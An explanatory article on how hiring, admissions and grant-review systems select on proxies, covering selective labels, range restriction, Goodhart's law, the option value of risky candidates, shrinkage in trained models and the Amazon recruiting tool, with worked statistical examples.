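# Selecting on observable proxies and keeping room for outliers: evidence from hiring, admissions and grantmaking

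## What do selection systems choose on, and what is an outlier?

A selection system is any procedure, human or automated, that ranks or filters candidates when there are more candidates than places. Employers use one to fill jobs, universities to fill courses, and research funders to divide a budget among proposals. When they choose, selectors can't see how a person or project will turn out, so they rely on proxies. A proxy is something observable, such as grades, a CV, a test score or a reviewer's rating, that selectors use in place of the quality they care about.

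Selection systems increasingly rank candidates using statistical models fitted to past cases. This has intensified an old worry that a system tuned to typical candidates rejects unusual ones, including a few who would have done something extraordinary. Judging that worry requires being clear about what these systems select on and what "unusual" means.

### One application, from form to result

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, is a well-documented example. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) reports what happened to 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008 for the R01, the agency's standard grant for a single project of up to five years.

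An application consists of recorded features: the research plan, the applicant's publications, the institution and the budget. Three assigned reviewers read it closely and score it, and their average score determines whether the full committee discusses it. Committees discussed 48% of the applications. After a discussion, every eligible member scores the application, and the agency converts the average into a percentile. The percentile is the share of applications before that committee that did as well or better, so a lower percentile is better.

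The NIH's institutes do not apply a strict cut-off. They funded about 95% of applications in the best ten percentiles, 57% of those between the 15th and 20th percentiles, and 3% of those between the 35th and 40th. Staff also use their own judgement, and about 15% of awards went to applications that would not have been funded on scores alone. Overall, 17.4% of applicants got money, usually less than they had asked for. The resulting papers and citations came years later.

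Hiring and admissions work in much the same way, with an interview or an admissions tutor in place of the committee. Anyone automating part of the process has to choose a label, the recorded answer that a model learns to predict for each past case. An imitation model learns from past human decisions or scores, so its predictions count as correct only when they match the committee's judgment. An outcome model learns from later results, such as job performance or citations, and could in principle disagree with the committee and be right.

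Decision labels and outcome labels do not exist for the same cases. In an example from *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), every call to a child-maltreatment hotline has a recorded screening decision, but outcomes exist only for the calls that staff screened in. Outcome labels can also be poor measures of what the selector wants. *Artificial or intelligent?* points out that there is no agreement in medical admissions on what a "good doctor" is, so it is unclear what a model should learn to predict. Lindner and Nakamura similarly criticize citations as a measure, because scientists choose them partly for their usefulness in an argument.

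### Four things that people call an outlier

Suppose a medical school that mostly admits school-leavers gets an application from a 41-year-old former paramedic. She is an outlier in the strict sense, because her features are unlike those of most past applicants, but the school can't judge from this alone how good she is.

Now suppose the school has admitted 300 older career-changers like her over the years, and that their final marks averaged 66 with a standard deviation of 5. With n past cases of one kind whose results have a standard deviation of σ, the error in the estimated average is about σ/√n, which here is 5/√300, or only 0.3 of a mark. This error is the model uncertainty, which is how uncertain the average result for cases of this kind remains given the data. The outcome spread is how widely results vary among such cases even when their average is known. Here it is 5 marks, which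 is also modest. She is unusual, but she will probably graduate with a mark in the sixties and become a perfectly good doctor.

Outcomes can vary widely even when a candidate is not unusual. An investor may have seen thousands of founders with the same sort of degree and the same sort of software company, and so know the average return well, yet the results still run from nothing to a stock-market listing. More data will not shrink this outcome spread, though four times as many cases would halve the model uncertainty about the average. A wide spread can even attract a selector who can keep the good results and drop the bad ones, which is called option value. When an applicant has a qualification the school has never seen, model uncertainty is high, and nobody can yet say whether the outcome spread is also wide.

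Exceptional success is a result at the far upper end of the distribution, such as a paper among the 1% most cited or a startup that goes public. It comes after selection, so selectors can't observe it when they choose, and many people who achieve it looked ordinary on paper. Inferring that an unusual candidate might be brilliant therefore requires evidence that candidates of this kind vary widely and that the range extends high enough to include exceptional success.

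### What nobody records about the rejected

Evidence on how rejected applicants would have performed is hard to get. In 1942 the US Army Air Forces began screening would-be aircrew with aptitude tests, and it eventually rejected about 70% of the new trainees who took the classification tests on those tests alone. Its psychologists could then no longer check the tests properly, because nobody who failed ever flew. So in 1943 they recruited 1,311 men for pilot training regardless of their scores, and kept the aptitude scores out of the men's service records so that instructors could not see them. *The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947) reports that about 42% of the men had failed the qualifying examination and that only 20% of the whole group earned their wings.

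Selectors usually see results only for the cases they selected, a problem known as selective labels. Bail is the standard example. If a judge detains a defendant, no one finds out whether that person would have turned up for trial (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists hiring pipelines and student placement among the fields where researchers have met the same problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) dates its formal treatment in machine learning to 2017, though medical statisticians had described a closely related problem, verification bias, in 1983. Verification bias arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already look ill, which distorts estimates of the first test's accuracy.

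The common corrections for this gap give extra weight to admitted cases that resemble the rejected ones, but if a committee has always rejected a certain kind of candidate, there are no such cases to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when every relevant fact is on record. Judges and interviewers also often notice things that never reach the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as a further obstacle that, without extra assumptions, leaves only partial answers about whether an algorithm would do better. The same gap affects tests of a finished system because, as *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) observes, the test data come from the decisions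 that the system is meant to improve.

Selective labels also make a proxy look weaker among those admitted than it is among all applicants. People admitted on a proxy all have high scores on it, so their scores differ little, and small differences predict little. Psychologists call this range restriction. Lindner and Nakamura cite a pilot-selection test by Robert Thorndike, whose correlation with passing the course was 0.64 in the full group and 0.18 among the top-scoring 13%. The textbook formula for normally distributed variables predicts a fall only to about 0.34, so range restriction may not explain the whole drop. By the same formula, a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome among all applicants would have a correlation of only about 0.25 among the top-scoring 17%, roughly the share that the NIH funds.

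Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, studied 102,740 funded grants with percentiles of 20 or better and found that the scores barely separated the productive grants from the rest. This is a fair criticism of a funder that treats the 8th percentile as better than the 14th, but it is not evidence that reviewers cannot tell the top fifth from the bottom half, because the bottom half got no money and produced no results to compare. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argued that studies of this design cannot settle the matter. They add that staff hand-pick the few poorly scored applications that do get funded and then negotiate changes to the projects, so these applications do not represent others with the same scores well.

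Hiring researchers disagree about how much to correct the correlations they observe between test scores and job performance. A widely cited summary from 1998 put the correlation for general mental ability tests at 0.51. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) put it at 0.31, with a later update of 0.23. Their reason for the lower figure is that about 80% of the underlying studies tested people already in the job, whose employers had hired them on some other basis. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues) sets out the arithmetic. Hiring the top half of applicants on a test cuts the standard deviation of its scores to 0.60 of the original, which justifies raising the observed correlation by about two thirds. Hiring on something only moderately related to the test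 usually justifies an increase of less than a tenth. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* rejects this and argues that the vast majority of such studies do need correcting. On either view, estimating how well a hiring proxy predicts performance among all applicants partly means estimating how people who were never hired would have performed.

### How far to trust a proxy at the top

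If the proxy and true quality are both normally distributed with correlation r, and each is scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then a candidate who scores z on the proxy has an expected quality of r × z. The actual quality of candidates with that score varies around this value with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). At r = 0.5, candidates at the threshold of the proxy's top 1% (z = 2.33) are on average only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

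The estimates by Sackett and colleagues are a reasonable guide to realistic values of r. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same planned questions, average 0.42. Unstructured interviews average 0.19 and years of experience 0.07. Combinations of common predictors average 0.47. The table applies the normal model to a range of correlations.

| Correlation r | Proxy of about this strength | Expected quality at the proxy's top-1% threshold | Share of the true top 1% found in the proxy's top 1% |
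|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | Unstructured interview | 0.44 | 3% |
| 0.42 | Structured interview | 0.98 | 9% |
| 0.50 | Slightly above the average combination | 1.16 | 13% |
| 0.70 | | 1.63 | 27% |
| 0.90 | | 2.09 | 54% |

With 10,000 applicants for 100 places and r = 0.5, the system admits about 13 of the 100 best people, whereas a lottery would admit about one. About half of the 100 best are in the proxy's top tenth, so many of those the system misses are not far down the list.

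The candidates missed in this calculation have ordinary files and somewhat unlucky scores. We should expect any imperfect proxy to miss some brilliant people, so the lists of brilliant people rejected by committees, common in writing on this subject, do not by themselves show a bias against unusual candidates.

Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, makes the same point with basketball. Height helps, and the average player in the NBA, the top US league, is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men do not play in it. As Lewis illustrates, a scatter plot of two correlated traits forms an ellipse, which has no sharp corner where the highest values of both traits would meet.

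### Goodhart's law, and errors with heavy tails

This problem is generally called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular form comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four forms, two of which require only selection on a proxy.

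In the regressional form, choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors, as the table shows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a score. The discount gives the selector realistic expectations, but it does not change who gets in if every candidate's score is equally noisy, since multiplying all the scores by 0.5 keeps them in the same order. The order changes only when some scores are noisier than others and are therefore moved further toward the average, an adjustment called shrinkage.

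The extremal form is more serious for outliers. It occurs when selection reaches candidates for whom the usual relationship between proxy and quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit. Similarly, a university might learn from applicants with two to ten publications that more papers go with better research, and then receive an application from someone with 150. Unusual candidates by definition resemble few past ones, so their scores are extrapolations and can be too high or too low.

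The table also assumed normal errors, and the results change if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are small and a few are enormous. A forged transcript or a leaked exam paper produces that kind of error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the proxy as quality plus an independent error. With normal errors, the correlation between proxy and quality among the top scorers fades extremely slowly as the cutoff rises. If the errors follow a power law and have a thicker tail than quality does, the correlation can turn negative, so that a higher score among the top scorers indicates lower quality. This happens because a weak candidate needs a huge error to clear a high cutoff, and under a power law an error that large tends to push the score far past it. If quality has the thicker tail, the correlation among top scorers approaches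 1.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper on training language models, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a matching result about averages. Suppose a selector admits only candidates above a threshold and keeps raising it. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is sufficiently lighter-tailed, the average quality of those admitted falls back to that of the whole pool. If the errors are light-tailed, it rises without limit, provided quality has no ceiling. Both papers rely mainly on the assumption that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems not to hold in practice, and both describe limits that a real selector may never approach. They do show that the case for being very selective depends on whether extreme scores come more often from extreme quality or from extreme error, which few selectors have measured.

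An imitation model is trained on reviewers' judgements of mostly ordinary applications. Does that training lead it to reject unusual ones? If so, is that a loss, given that unusual applicants may not vary widely in how well they do or include any exceptional successes? The second question is harder to answer because selectors have almost no record of how the people they rejected would have done.

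## When is an uncertain candidate worth more than a safe one?

Suppose a selector has one place to fill and two candidates. Based on past cases of each kind, she expects the safe candidate's result to average 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and the risky candidate's to average 55 with a standard deviation of 20. Both results are normally distributed. If her choice is final and she wants the highest expected result, she should take the safe candidate, because the risky candidate's wider spread doesn't raise the expected result.

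She might still choose the risky candidate if she valued exceptional success enough. That candidate has about a 4% chance of a result above 90, compared with about one in a billion for the safe candidate. If a result above 90 were worth an extra 125 points to her, the two candidates would be about equally good choices, even if her choice were final.

Otherwise, the case for the risky candidate depends on option value, which has three sources. The selector may be able to keep successes and drop failures, she may learn something that improves her later choices, or she may be choosing a group in which only the best result counts.

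### Keeping successes and dropping failures

Suppose the selector can try one candidate out and, if disappointed, fall back on someone who will certainly deliver 60. She then ends up with the larger of the two results. For a normally distributed result X with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a fallback worth b, the expected maximum is

E[max(X, b)] = b + (μ − b) × Φ(d) + σ × φ(d), where d = (μ − b)/σ.

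Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d, and φ(d) is the height of the bell curve at d. For the safe candidate, d is 0 and the formula gives 60 + 5 × 0.399, or about 62.0. For the risky candidate, d is −0.25 and the formula gives 60 − 5 × 0.401 + 20 × 0.387, or about 65.7. The safe candidate beats the fallback half the time, by an average of 4 points, while the risky one beats it only 40% of the time but by an average of 14 points.

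The value of an uncertain candidate depends as much on having a good fallback as on a wide spread of possible outcomes. With a fallback of 40, the expected values are 60.0 for the safe candidate and 57.6 for the risky one. The risky candidate becomes the better choice only when the fallback rises above about 48. An employer with a strong reserve list can therefore take more risks than one with no other candidates.

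The cost of the trial must be subtracted from these figures. A trial of the risky candidate is worthwhile if it costs less than 5.7 points, and a trial of the safe one if it costs less than 2.0. At a cost of 4, trying the risky candidate is worth 61.7 and trying the safe one is worth 58.0, which is less than the 60 the selector could have had without a trial.

### Whom to try first

A selector can often try several candidates in turn and keep the best. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, framed this problem as Pandora choosing among closed boxes, and solved it. Each box has a known cost of opening and a known probability distribution for the reward inside. Pandora can open as many boxes as she likes but keep only one reward.

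Weitzman proved that Pandora can choose her best next step using one number for each closed box, which he called its reservation price. This is the fallback reward at which she would be indifferent between opening the box and leaving it shut. When results arrive without delay, the reservation price z solves E[(X − z)⁺] = c, where X is the box's reward and c is the cost of opening it, a form given in *The Markovian Price of Information* (2019). The left-hand side is the average amount by which the reward exceeds z, counting any shortfall as zero. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once her best reward so far is higher than the reservation price of every closed box.

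The table applies the rule to the two candidates, with a sure 60 in reserve.

| Cost of each trial | Reservation price, safe candidate | Reservation price, risky candidate | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | 80.1 | Try the risky one, then the safe one if the best so far is below 62.5 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 73.0 | Try only the risky one |
| 4 | 56.8 | 64.9 | Try only the risky one |
| 6 | 54.3 | 59.3 | Take the sure 60 |

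When the cost is 1, starting with the risky candidate has an expected value of 65.3, compared with 65.0 for starting with the safe one, so the order matters only slightly.

The margin is just as thin in Weitzman's own example. A firm wants a cheaper way to make a product and can develop one or both of two technologies, but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the firm should develop omega first, because starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9. If omega succeeds, the firm can stop without developing alpha, whereas if alpha came first and saved only 55, the firm would still go on to develop omega.

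The reservation price does not depend on how bad the bad outcomes are, because Pandora can always leave a poor reward in its box. For a project that either succeeds or yields nothing, with no delay, it equals the expected net gain divided by the probability of success. If two projects each have an expected net gain of 10, one that succeeds half the time has a reservation price of 20 and one that succeeds one time in twenty has a reservation price of 200, so Pandora opens the long shot first.

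Weitzman acknowledged that the rule is fragile. It assumes that Pandora knows the distributions, is neutral about risk and can open every box. If the firm in his example could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, lets the searcher take a box without opening it, and finds that the order in which to open boxes and the point at which to stop can then both change. Her version is closer to hiring, since employers can hire without a trial. In the running example, the sure 60 could equally be the safe candidate, hired without a trial and with an expected value of 60.

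### Learning for later choices

In Weitzman's model, opening one of Pandora's boxes reveals nothing about the others. He thought it plausible that, other things being equal, Pandora should prefer a box whose contents are correlated with the rest, because opening it would also tell her something about them. But he saw no simple rule for how much that information was worth.

To see where the value comes from, suppose the selector in the example fills places every year but cannot drop anyone she has chosen. She thinks the average result for risky candidates is equally likely to be 45 or 65. Individual results vary around the true average with a standard deviation of about 17, so the overall mean is still 55 and the overall standard deviation is still 20.

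She would learn very little from one risky admission. Twenty would let her estimate the average with a standard error of about 4, enough to tell 45 from 65 almost every time. The expected loss from this pilot is 5 points per place, or 100 points in all. If the average turns out to be 65, she gains 5 points on every later place she gives to a risky candidate instead of a safe one, and if it turns out to be 45, she goes back to safe candidates. Her expected gain is 2.5 points per later place, which makes up that loss after about 40 places.

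Only model uncertainty has this kind of value. Once a selector knows that risky candidates average 55, she learns nothing useful from admitting another one. Some algorithms add an exploration bonus to the scores of candidates about whom the system knows little. A selector who will never face the same choice again, or who keeps no record of results, should not accept a lower expected result in exchange for the information.

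### When only the best result counts

A funder that backs ten teams working on the same problem may need only one of them to solve it. If the results of k independent candidates follow the same normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best result is μ + σ × m, where m is the expected largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Number chosen | m | Expected best of a safe group | Expected best of a risky group |
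|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 62.8 | 66.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 67.7 | 85.8 |

The risky group is already ahead with two places. With ten, it has about a one in three chance of at least one result above 90, although its average is still 55. The gain shrinks if the candidates tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the expected best result among ten risky candidates falls from 85.8 to 76.8.

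Most selection systems score candidates one at a time, so it matters whether individual scores can serve this aim. *Team Performance with Test Scores* (Kleinberg and Raghu, 2015) studies teams whose performance is the expected best result among their members. One example is an admissions committee that cares about how successful the most successful person it admits will become.

Ranking candidates by average result can fail badly when only the best result counts. Suppose some candidates always produce slightly more than 1, while others have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing 1,000 and otherwise produce nothing. The reliable candidates have the higher average, but the best result from ten of them is only about 1, while the expected best result from ten long shots is about 10. In general, a team of k people chosen by average can be up to k times worse than the best possible team.

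Kleinberg and Raghu propose scoring each candidate's potential instead, defined as the expected best of k independent attempts by that person. For a team of ten, the safe candidate's potential is 67.7 and the risky candidate's is 85.8. They prove that choosing the candidates with the highest potential always gives a team within a constant factor, just under 30, of the best one, whatever the team's size. This guarantee is loose. For a team of ten it is weaker than the guarantee for ranking by averages, so the theorem helps only with large teams, though choosing by potential may do much better in practice than in the worst case.

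No score that rates candidates individually can always identify the best team, because a candidate's worth depends on who else is on it. In one of Kleinberg and Raghu's examples, a two-person team is judged by its better member's output. The second member can be a safe candidate who always produces 1 or a risky one who has an even chance of producing 4/3 or nothing. If the first member also always produces 1, the risky candidate is the better choice, giving an expected result of 7/6 rather than 1. If the first member has an even chance of producing 2 or nothing, the safe candidate is better, giving 3/2 rather than 4/3. The best team can therefore include both safe and risky members.

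The result also depends on how team performance is measured. If it is measured by the number of distinct perspectives members bring, Kleinberg and Raghu prove that scoring candidates individually can't reliably identify a good team, because the scores don't reflect how much candidates' perspectives overlap. *Submodular Maximization using Test Scores* (2016) extends the method to assigning people among several teams, with a separate score for each candidate on each team.

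### Who keeps the gain in hiring

In *Hiring Risky Workers* (1998), the economist Edward Lazear applied the option argument to employers, who can often end a bad match. In an example from a textbook chapter, *Sorting & Investing in Employees*, an investment bank chooses between Gupta, who will produce £200,000 a year, and Svensen, whose background is unusual. Svensen is equally likely to produce £500,000 or lose the bank £100,000 a year. Both have an expected output of £200,000 a year, and both would earn £100,000.

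Over ten years the bank makes £1 million from Gupta. It needs one year to find out which kind of worker Svensen is. If she is a star, it makes £4 million over the ten years. If not, it loses £200,000 and dismisses her after the first year. The expected profit is £1.9 million, nearly twice the profit from Gupta. If the bank would replace her with someone like Gupta for the other nine years, the expected profit rises to £2.35 million.

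The chapter then raises the objection that other banks will offer Svensen up to £500,000 if they can see that she is a star and she would be a star anywhere. Her employer, which paid for the experiment, must match those offers or lose her. Either way, its profit disappears and the gain goes to her.

Lazear's theory applies only if the employer has some advantage over its rivals, such as knowing things about its workers that other firms don't, or having workers who find it hard to change jobs. Some of the uncertainty must also be about how well the worker suits that particular firm, because uncertainty about general ability gives the first employer no option value.

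Even when these conditions hold, the employer may not keep much of the gain. Bollinger and Hotchkiss (2003) explain in *The Upside Potential of Hiring Risky Workers* that the theory predicts firms will compete for risky workers from the start and so pay them more than safe workers with the same average output. The longer the worker's career, the higher this premium. They found support for the theory in baseball salaries, but baseball teams had unusually strong control over young players.

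Researchers disagree about how well rival employers can identify good workers. Oyer and Schaefer (2010), in *Personnel Economics*, review two analyses of the same US survey. Schönberg (2007) found that other employers mostly learn about a worker as fast as the current one does, with some exception for more educated workers. Kahn (2009) concluded that the current employer's private knowledge matters more. The answer probably varies by trade and place. About 3% of college-educated men in California's computer industry changed employers each month, compared with 1.95% nationwide, and California does not enforce agreements barring workers from joining competitors. Star securities analysts did worse for a long time after changing firms, which suggests that part of their success was specific to the old firm, although their new employers may instead have overpaid for a lucky run.

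Competing job offers matter much less to a public research funder, which can count a discovery as a success even if the scientist has since moved to another university. A company that wants to keep the profits has less reason to take a chance on an uncertain candidate.

The person making the decision may have even less reason to choose the uncertain candidate. The textbook reports that managers who are taught the Svensen example typically reject its conclusion and say they would hire more cautiously, and it suggests that they expect to be blamed for a bad hire. An organisation that wants its managers to take such risks would have to stop punishing them when those hires fail.

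### When option value vanishes or turns negative

If the bank could not dismiss Svensen for ten years, her failure would cost it £2 million, and she and Gupta would be worth the same. If her failure cost any more than that, Gupta would be the better choice.

Employers do seem to respond to this. In 2001 Sweden let firms with ten or fewer workers exempt two people from a rule that required them to lay off their newest workers first. Butschek and Sauermann (2025), in *The effect of employment protection on firms' worker selection*, compared these firms with slightly larger ones. The small firms hired more people and lowered their standards a little. The estimated ability of their weakest hire in a year fell by about 2% of a standard deviation, or 7% when measured by school grades at age 15. They also hired more young, foreign-born and long-term unemployed people. This fits the theory, but the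 study did not test whether the extra hires had more varied results or included any exceptional ones.

Dropping a failed candidate also doesn't help if they have already caused serious harm. Weitzman notes that his model can include a chance that opening a box causes a catastrophic accident, which eliminates all rewards and ends the search. In the running example, a 9% chance of such an accident would make even a free trial of the risky candidate worth less than the sure 60. This is why trainee surgeons and airline pilots need supervision during a trial.

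Some work depends on its weakest part. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes public goods whose supply depends on the largest single contribution from those that depend on the smallest. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, applies a similar idea to production in which a mistake in any of several tasks reduces the value of the whole product. In this kind of work, a wide spread of possible results is a disadvantage. The expected worst result among ten safe candidates is 52.3, compared with 24.2 among ten risky ones.

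A selector with one place to fill and no second attempt can't benefit from the best member of a group or replace a candidate who fails. Kleinberg and Raghu's potential score then equals the candidate's average, so the safe candidate scores higher, by 60 to 55.

Finally, the selector has to be able to recognise success. The expected value of 65.7 in the running example holds only if a trial reveals the true result. If the trial's verdict correlates at only 0.5 with the true result, the expected value of trying the risky candidate falls to 62.0. At 0.19, the figure that Sackett and colleagues give for unstructured interviews, it is 60.2, and trying the safe candidate is slightly better. A verdict that comes too late doesn't help either. By the time citations show which NIH grants succeeded, the agency has usually spent the money. It can still learn for later rounds, and it can gain from backing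 many long shots if one great discovery would make up for the rest.

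## Do models trained on past judgements push unusual cases down?

In the running example, the selector knew the average result for each kind of candidate. A model has to estimate those averages from past cases, few of which involve unusual candidates. Whether the model underrates these candidates depends on what its labels record, how training treats rare cases, and what the application form leaves out.

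### What the label records

Suppose a funder's reviewers give proposals from independent researchers an average score of 40 and proposals from university staff an average of 60, although both kinds of project would turn out equally well. An imitation model fitted to those scores will predict about 40 for the next independent researcher's proposal, and adding more of these reviewers' scores will only bring the prediction closer to 40. An outcome model could correct this only if the funder had backed enough independent researchers to provide data on how their projects turned out.

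The hiring firm pymetrics trained models on its clients' current employees, and some universities built admissions programs to copy past decisions. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) found that, at one large company, the scores from models trained on who eventually got hired matched later job ratings more closely than those from a model trained to mimic recruiters, though few hires had ratings.

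Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known case of a model picking up a bias from old applications. The hope was to feed in 100 résumés and hire the top five, according to a quotation from the original Reuters story reproduced by the Social Science Research Council. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reports that engineers started work in 2014 and had realised by 2015 that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. They had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

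The engineers then made the gendered terms neutral. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* adds that the company abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not be sure the tool would not discriminate in other ways. The case is only weak evidence about outliers. Women were a minority of applicants but not a rare type, and the Arab News version says the tool returned results almost at random, so it probably rejected many conventional candidates too.

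### What training does to rare cases

Developers usually fit a model by making its average error on past cases as small as possible. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, works out what this implies when the outcome is simply success or failure. Group the cases by their recorded features x. If n(x) of the N cases have features x, and a share q(x) of them succeeded, then a model that predicts a success probability of p(x) has an average squared error of

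Σ (n(x)/N) × [q(x) × (1 − p(x))² + (1 − q(x)) × p(x)²].

The bracketed term is smallest when p(x) = q(x), so the best prediction for anyone is the success rate of people with the same recorded features.

The weight n(x)/N explains why training can leave large errors on rare cases. Suppose 10,000 past results have a standard deviation of 20, and two of them, from an unusual type of candidate, average 80. Predicting 50 for both adds only 0.18 to an average squared error of about 400. If correcting those two predictions would make the model even slightly worse on common cases, training will leave them uncorrected.

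A model could instead predict 80 for the unusual type, but two results are mostly luck. Statisticians handle this with shrinkage, which mixes a type's own results with a number of imaginary cases at the overall mean:

estimate = (k × overall mean + n × type average) / (k + n),

where n is the number of real cases and k is the number of imaginary ones. Many machine-learning methods do something similar by penalising extreme weights. The table uses an overall mean of 50 and k = 10.

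| Type of candidate | Past cases | Their average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 200 | 62 | 61.4 |
| Unusual, did well | 2 | 80 | 55.0 |
| Unusual, perfect results | 2 | 100 | 58.3 |
| Unusual, did badly | 2 | 20 | 45.0 |

The common type outranks the unusual one by 61.4 to 55, even though its past cases did much worse on average.

This is the right answer if the aim is to be as accurate as possible on average. The correct k is the variance of results within a type divided by the variance of the true averages between types. If results within a type have a standard deviation of 20, then k = 10 means that true averages differ between types with a standard deviation of only 6.3. A type with a true average of 80 would be almost five standard deviations from the mean, so two lucky results are a much more likely explanation. Over many types with two cases each, the root-mean-square error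 is about 14 points for the raw average and about 6 for the shrunken estimate.

Shrinkage also protects against flukes. Among 1,000 unusual types with two cases each, about 26 would have a raw average of 80 or more. A selector who relied on those averages would expect results of about 86 from these types but get about 56.

### Why the cut-off matters

Shrinkage moves estimates toward the middle, so it raises the score of an unusual type whose first two cases did badly. A school that rejects only its weakest 5% of applicants would therefore rarely reject anyone from a type it has hardly seen.

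The effect reverses when only the top 5% get in. Suppose a system scores candidates purely by type, and most types in the pool have about 200 past cases. With the numbers above, the cut-off is then an estimate of about 60. Roughly one in twenty unusual types has a true average above that cut-off. But a type with only two past cases can't reach it on a scale that stops at 100, because even two perfect results give an estimate of only 58.3.

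*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) compares selection rules when one group's estimates are noisier than another's. When places are scarce, ranking by raw estimates selects many more candidates from the noisier group. The rule that maximises expected quality selects fewer of them than any other rule compared. The pattern reverses once more than half the candidates get in.

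A selector who will choose only once and wants the best average result should accept this. Even a selector who cares only about results above 90 should prefer the common type here, because a candidate of that type has a 7.7% chance of such a result, compared with 4.6% for the unusual type. Both chances are calculated with the same spread of outcomes, and the unusual type would need a wider spread to have the higher chance.

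There is about a one in seven chance that the unusual type's true average is higher than the common type's, which matters to a selector who will choose again. With seven past cases averaging 80 instead of two, the unusual type's estimate would rise to 62.4, above the common type's, but a system that never admits anyone of this type will never collect the other five. Li and colleagues criticise standard hiring algorithms for the same reason, since they can favour groups with proven track records.

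The ranking also depends on k. If types differed more than assumed, the correct k would be smaller, and at k = 3 the unusual type would lead by 62.0 to 61.8. Developers often choose one strength of shrinkage for a whole dataset by testing which predicts best, and nearly all the test cases are ordinary. If unusual types vary more than common ones, that choice will shrink their estimates too much.

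### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

There is good evidence that a model trained on a person's past judgements often predicts outcomes better than that person does.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes describes his 1971 study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon's psychology department. In 1969 the faculty rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from "dropped out" to "outstanding". The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with these later ones. For a linear model fitted to reproduce the committee's ratings, the correlation was 0.25. For a regression trained on the faculty's ratings, it was 0.38 when tested on students left out of the fitting. An equally weighted sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had the highest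 correlation, at 0.48.

The same thing happened in four other datasets that Dawes reviews. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
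| Student grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. An admissions tutor might weigh grades heavily in one file and hardly at all in the next, for no good reason, while a model fitted to all her ratings applies her average policy every time. For his column of random weights, Dawes and a colleague generated 10,000 sets for each dataset, fixing only whether each measure should count for or against a candidate. On average these did about as well as the models of the judges, which undermines the idea that such models work by distilling expertise. The experts contributed their knowledge of which measures mattered and in which direction.

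The Oregon admissions figures are less reliable than their fame suggests. The committee kept changing its rating scale, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the 0.19 correlation, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.56. The committee had also chosen these students partly on its own ratings, so range restriction probably lowers its correlation more than the others.

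A larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula judged the same kind of applicant from similar information. In many of them, the experts had more information than the formula used.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
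|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

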